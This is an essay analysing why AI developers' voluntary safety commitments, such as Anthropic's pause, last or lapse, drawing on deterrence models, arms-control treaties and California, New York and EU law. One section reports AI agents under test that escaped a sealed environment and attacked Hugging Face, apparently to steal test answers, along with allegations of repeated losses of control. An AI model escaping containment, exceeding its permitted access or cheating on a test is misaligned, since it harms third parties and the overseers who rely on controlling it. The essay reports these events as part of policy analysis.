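Anthropic's pause in November slightly weakens the case for dropping the duty to pause. The company had argued that a developer that pauses alone may fall behind, but it paused alone for at least six weeks without obvious harm, and its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It could also afford to wait, having just raised $81 billion in the largest stock market launch on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The old duty had no time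 limit, though. If the missing safeguard had needed two years of research, Anthropic would have had to wait that long, and investors would probably have reacted differently.

The larger difference is that outsiders can no longer tell whether Anthropic keeps its word. Suppose that in January its security has improved but its alignment research has not. Under the old policy, critics could have compared the published safeguards with those in place and called further training a breach. Now Amodei can decide that progress is satisfactory and start training without breaking a promise, because Anthropic hasn't published the higher standard that the model must meet.

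Decisions of this kind are also hard to predict. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as showing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, except by admitting outside evaluators. A month later, Anthropic slowed down slightly on its own, which was more than it had promised. Future decisions could also surprise people by falling short of the company's promises.

A rule that forces a company to stop when a model crosses a threshold gives its staff a strong reason to conclude that no model has crossed it. Case-by-case decisions don't create this incentive, and they can also respond to dangers that a rule's drafters didn't foresee. Anthropic admitted in February that its assessments had become subjective. By November, reaching the threshold triggered reports and security projects but no pause, and Anthropic declared the threshold reached before the evidence was conclusive. Removing the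 pause may have made that admission easier.

The old duty pressed Anthropic to prepare safeguards in time, though it seems never to have forced the company to stop training. Anthropic had to have its ASL-3 safeguards ready when it released Claude Opus 4, and in 2026 it still described this kind of pressure, which it calls a "forcing function", as one of the policy's successes. A voluntary delay creates much less of this pressure, because nobody can start building safeguards months ahead for a pause that the chief executive hasn't decided on yet.

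Anthropic may still turn the decision into a rule. Amodei hopes to formalise the November steps over time, and the company plans to publish a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The delayed training could begin at about the same time. If the framework states what security and alignment the next model needs, outsiders can compare that standard with what Anthropic has in place when training starts.

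## What makes self-restraint last

For more than two years, Anthropic held to its duty to pause while this required little sacrifice. It withdrew the duty when the sacrifice looked likely to grow. A simple model shows why promises end when they become harder to keep, and arms control includes examples that have lasted longer than any promise about AI.

### When a promise is worth keeping

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker explained crime as a calculation in which people weigh their gain from an offence against the chance of punishment and its severity. The same reasoning applies to an army or a company that has promised restraint. It keeps the promise as long as:

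> cost of keeping it < (chance of detection × penalty) + value placed on restraint itself

Some people who promise restraint care about it for its own sake. But outsiders can't measure how much they care, and the next president or chief executive may not feel the same way, so the examples here leave that motive out.

Suppose that an institution would gain 100, in any unit, by breaking a promise and would lose 300 if caught. It keeps the promise only if the chance of detection is above one third. If a war or a commercial race raises the gain to 250, the chance has to be above five sixths. An inspectorate that catches four breaches in five was more than enough to deter a breach before but no longer is, even though the promise and the inspections haven't changed. Once the gain passes 300, even certain detection won't deter a breach.

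In the model, a promiser either keeps its word or secretly breaks it. Google and Anthropic instead changed the text of their promises in public. Detection doesn't matter when the withdrawal is open, and the only penalty is whatever critics, customers and staff impose. If that penalty is 40 and keeping the promise means giving up 100, the promise won't last, however good the inspectors are. For most promises of self-restraint, the penalty for withdrawing openly probably matters more than the penalty for cheating.

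The model also assumes that a breach is indisputable, but the promiser can often argue that the wording allowed what it did. It further assumes that the person who decides to break the promise bears the penalty. In a company, the executive who approves a risky release may have left by the time a court imposes a fine.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some promises bind only while every rival keeps a similar one. If each rival independently has a 10 per cent chance of defecting, such a promise has a 59 per cent chance of surviving with five rivals (0.9⁵) and a 35 per cent chance with ten (0.9¹⁰).

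If the promiser also wrongly concludes 5 per cent of the time that a faithful rival has defected, the commitment's chance of surviving with five rivals falls to 46 per cent. A small change in drafting helps a lot, since a clause that lapses only when a second rival defects survives 92 per cent of the time.

Real rivals' decisions to defect are linked. If one event, such as a technical breakthrough, would make all five defect together or not at all, the clause survives 90 per cent of the time. Contagion has the opposite effect, because when all the companies have the same clause, the first defection releases everyone else. The model also takes the 0.1 chance of defection as given, although a rival that benefits from the others' restraint has a reason not to end it. Some companies would promise nothing without such a clause, so it may be fairer to compare a promise that includes one with no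 promise at all.

### Lasers and landmines

In October 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol that bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. The protocol precisely states what it covers. It protects the naked eye and eyes with ordinary glasses, and it defines blindness partly by a score on a standard eye chart. Armies may still use lasers to guide bombs, measure distance, dazzle people temporarily and destroy cameras, and the protocol doesn't cover accidental blinding during such uses. It bans use and transfer but not development, and it doesn't provide for inspections. More than 100 states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. None has left, and none is known to have used a banned laser in war.

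With no inspectors, the chance of detection is modest, so much of this record must be due to how little armies give up by complying. They already have rifles to stop enemy soldiers. Few armies wanted what the ban prohibits, just as few wanted to take people out of control of nuclear launch.

Landmines are useful to militaries, and American policy on them has changed with almost every president. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. President Clinton aimed to join by 2006 if the military found alternatives. President Bush dropped that aim in 2004 but gave up long-lived mines, keeping those that destroy or disarm themselves. President Obama limited use to the Korean peninsula in 2014, and President Trump lifted the limit in 2020. President Biden restored it in 2022, then made an exception in 2024 to send mines to Ukraine. In December 2025 the Washington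 Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reversed the policy again.

The military value of landmines can't have changed as often as US policy on them did. The policy changed with the president, who could replace it without asking Congress or any ally. Only Bush's ban on long-lived mines lasted through the revisions of 2014, 2020 and 2022. The military gave up little under that ban, because self-destructing mines do much the same job.

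Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty after giving notice in 2025. All five border Russia, which never joined. Finland had destroyed about a million mines by 2015, when they seemed to have little use, but it wanted mines again after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

| | Blinding lasers | US landmine policy | Landmine treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | High | High within each version | High, with no reservations allowed |
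| Military usefulness | Low | Moderate | Low for most members, high next to Russia |
| Legal form | Treaty | Executive policy | Treaty |
| Exit | A year's notice; not during a war | A new policy | Six months' notice, with reasons; not during a war |
| Record | No withdrawals | Repeated reversals | Five withdrawals, more than 160 members left |

The usefulness of landmines explains which countries left the landmine treaty, but it can't explain the American reversals, which came from the legal form of the US commitment. The treaty's precise wording did not keep Finland in the treaty, but it did stop Finland from laying mines while claiming to comply, so Finland withdrew openly.

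The exit procedure delayed withdrawals and made states explain them, but it didn't change any state's decision. It constrained Ukraine more, because a state at war can't complete a withdrawal. In July 2025 Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the Ottawa Treaty instead, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. Blocking withdrawal may therefore lead a state to improvise another way out when the burden of staying is great enough.

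Three cases are too few to separate these factors properly. Still, the five withdrawals are a warning against relying on legal form alone, since the countries that withdrew were democracies with a good record of keeping treaties.

### Laws that hold a company to its own framework

A company can replace its safety framework at will, just as the US government can replace its landmine policy. California, New York and the European Union have tried to change this by making these voluntary frameworks a legal requirement, though they leave most of the content to the company.

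California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The developer must write, publish and comply with a framework, and it may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

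That deadline falls after the change, so a company can loosen a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change the following month. The law also sets no standard for a good justification. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so the Pentagon could in principle override a company's framework through its terms of purchase.

The fine is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. If breaking a rule let a company release a model three weeks early and earn an extra $20 million, one such fine wouldn't deter it even if it were certain to be caught. Publicity may be the larger penalty, but the law limits that too. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests (CalMatters, 2025), and the state's first annual summary isn't due until 2027. The special protection for whistleblowers covers only employees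 whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces that limit to late amendments.

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk. Amendments signed in March 2026 removed much of the act's force before it applied to anyone. They cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". But the amended act gives the state's financial regulator broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements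 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and a regulator can close a loophole faster than a legislature can.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A signatory must give the EU's AI Office its unredacted framework, and any update, within five business days of confirming it. Each update must include a log of what changed and why. The public may see only a summary.

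| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcement by early December 2026 | No fine made public | Not yet possible | No fine made public |

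For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3 per cent is $600 million. Under the model's assumptions, the European law is the only one of the three that could by itself outweigh the gain from an early release.

#### Two tests of the Californian law

The first public dispute came in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was the first model OpenAI rated as a high cybersecurity risk. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of leaving out the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that it needed them only for models that can also work alone for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in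 the safety report published with the model.

The company announced this reinterpretation of its rule on the day it needed it. The new reading may be an honest account of what the drafters meant, but a company that can decide what its own rule means at the time of release isn't much more constrained than one with no rule, unless a court later disagrees. The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Once the law punishes a company for breaking its framework, its lawyers also have a reason to write a vaguer one.

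In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, apparently to steal the answers to their test. A state official told an August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, meaning at least a bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls, that it do so outside a test designed to provoke this, and that the deception show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody can judge most of these conditions without the details that a report is supposed to supply. New York and Illinois copied the definition.

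The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November anyway. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites on its cover the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information from investigators, according to Johnson (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. No court has ruled on these allegations.

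If the suit succeeds, the older laws may do more to hold AI companies to their word than SB 53 has, since a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models. The complaint also shows a gap in the model, because a promiser can't weigh the chance of detection if it doesn't know it has lost control. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

Frameworks sometimes constrain companies without a lawsuit. In August, OpenAI said that its next model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks and that it had paused some internal work on the model while it strengthened security (Fortune, 2026). The pause came a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack, so embarrassment may have contributed as much as the framework did.

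### Notice before a change

A notice period requires an institution to announce a change to its commitment some time before the change takes effect. Staff, customers and regulators can then object while the old rule still applies, which makes the commitment harder to abandon. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute warned in 2026 that many developers were quietly walking back their safety commitments. A notice period would at least require them to announce such changes.

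The landmine treaty, for example, requires six months' notice to withdraw. Anthropic made a much weaker commitment in its 2024 policy, promising to publish any change before it took effect but setting no minimum notice, so one day would have been enough. If the policy had required 60 days' notice, Anthropic could not have narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. It would have had to meet the old standard at launch or delay the release by about seven weeks.

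Requiring notice before a rule changes can also backfire. A company that finds a rule dangerous or useless would have to keep following it for two months, and an exception for emergencies would tempt the company to claim one. The simplest fix is to require notice only for changes that loosen a rule. Somebody would then have to decide which changes those are, and a single edit can loosen a rule in some ways and tighten it in others, as the Pentagon's 2023 revision did.

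### Outside audit

An audit makes a broken promise more likely to be detected. In the first example, keeping the promise costs 100 and the penalty for breaking it is 300. An auditor who raises the chance of detection from 20 to 50 per cent raises the expected penalty from 60 to 150, which makes the promise worth keeping. If keeping it cost 250, the same auditor would not change the decision, because the expected penalty would still be lower than the cost.

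Among AI developers, METR's reviews of Anthropic come closest to independent outside review, but they have the usual weakness that the company controls what the reviewer may publish. Payment by the company under review is another problem. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services, a year before Enron's accounts turned out to be false.

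Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a better arrangement in a two-year experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Under the normal system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. Judging whether an AI model is safe is harder than measuring pollution, so auditors of AI models would have more room for honest error, but they too should report more truthfully if the companies they audit don't pay them.

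An early version of California's SB 53 would have made large developers hire independent auditors from 2030, but lawmakers dropped this in response to opposition, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The final law requires companies only to describe how they use outside assessors. The EU code goes further. Under it, companies should generally get an independent evaluation of the riskiest models, though a company can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

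### Boards and trusts that can refuse

Giving a body a veto over releases moves the decision away from the people who gain most from them. If its members own no shares and don't answer to investors, they lose less by holding back a release than the chief executive does.

In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board, which controlled the company and had no duty to make money for investors, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board was leaving. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but not enough support to keep him out. The dispute was about Altman's candour rather than a particular model, so it is an imperfect test of whether such a board could block a profitable release, but a veto of that kind would meet the same opposition.

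Anthropic's trust has a similar limit, since the company's founders and employees together can overrule it. OpenAI's current arrangement has more outside backing. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments that a safety committee of the non-profit could halt a release, so a state official could object if OpenAI abolished that power. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee would use it. If the committee never halts a release, they will not know whether its members saw no need to or were afraid to.

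### Binding several firms at once

If all the leading developers accept the same limit, none of them loses ground to the others by keeping it. Inspections and fines don't reduce this competitive disadvantage. Sixteen companies made parallel promises at the Seoul summit in 2024, and in autumn 2026 several began adopting a shared self-regulatory framework that President Trump had set out, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

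An agreement to slow down raises many more legal problems than publishing similar test results, which raises few. American antitrust law forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they sell, and good intentions are a poor defence. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978, because defendants can't justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. An agreement among AI companies to delay their next models for safety's sake would look much like the engineers' rule.

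Regulators have reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back equipment that would have reduced pollution. But regulators can also suspect agreements that help the public. In 2019 the department investigated four carmakers that had accepted stricter emission limits in a deal with California. It dropped the case after about five months, but a less patient company might have abandoned the deal before then.

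Companies have a few ways around the problem. Each can announce on its own what it would do if others did the same, as Anthropic does in its conditional clauses, although a court might treat a series of such announcements as a disguised agreement. They can ask the Justice Department for its view of a plan before they carry it out. Or they can lobby for a law, which rivals are allowed to do together. OpenAI has asked California to toughen SB 53, a law it once fought, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request may be sincere, and a tougher law would also bind OpenAI's competitors. In the model, this is a strength, because a company has less reason to abandon a limit that its rivals must also follow.

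### Fixed procedure, open content

All of these devices make a promise harder to change, which is a mistake if the promise is bad. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026) warns that legislating too early "risks entrenching ineffective policies", while waiting leaves people exposed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise defends transparency-based laws on the grounds that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

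Company frameworks give this argument some support. Anthropic's original three-month testing interval encouraged rushed tests, and a company that had promised never to change it would have kept testing badly. A computing threshold such as SB 53's 10^26 operations will also go out of date as developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing.

An institution can commit to a procedure for changing a rule and leave the rule itself open to change. California's SB 53 does this for its definitions: a state department must review them every year and recommend changes to the legislature. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has used this approach more successfully. Panels of scientists review the evidence at least every four years, and governments can then adjust the limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty. If they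 can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough. Governments have tightened the limits several times, which a single country could have blocked under the consensus rule of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

A company could copy this by setting rules for who may change its framework, how much notice they must give, what evidence they must publish and who checks it. Outsiders can verify that the company followed these rules more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe.

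Procedure alone isn't enough, though. A company could give 60 days' notice, publish a careful justification, get its trustees' consent and still remove every limit it had. A rule like EPA's for water permits, which stops a regulator from citing its own revised guidance as new information, would help. It would let a company drop a safeguard after discovering that it didn't work, but not merely because the company had changed its mind about how much risk to accept.

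A few limits probably shouldn't be open to revision. The ban on blinding lasers has needed none in three decades, because its drafters chose an act that they could define exactly and that armies could do without. An AI company could look for similar limits, such as a rule that no model may approve its own release. That rule would be easy to follow today, and the company should adopt it before AI does so much of the safety work that human approval becomes a burden.
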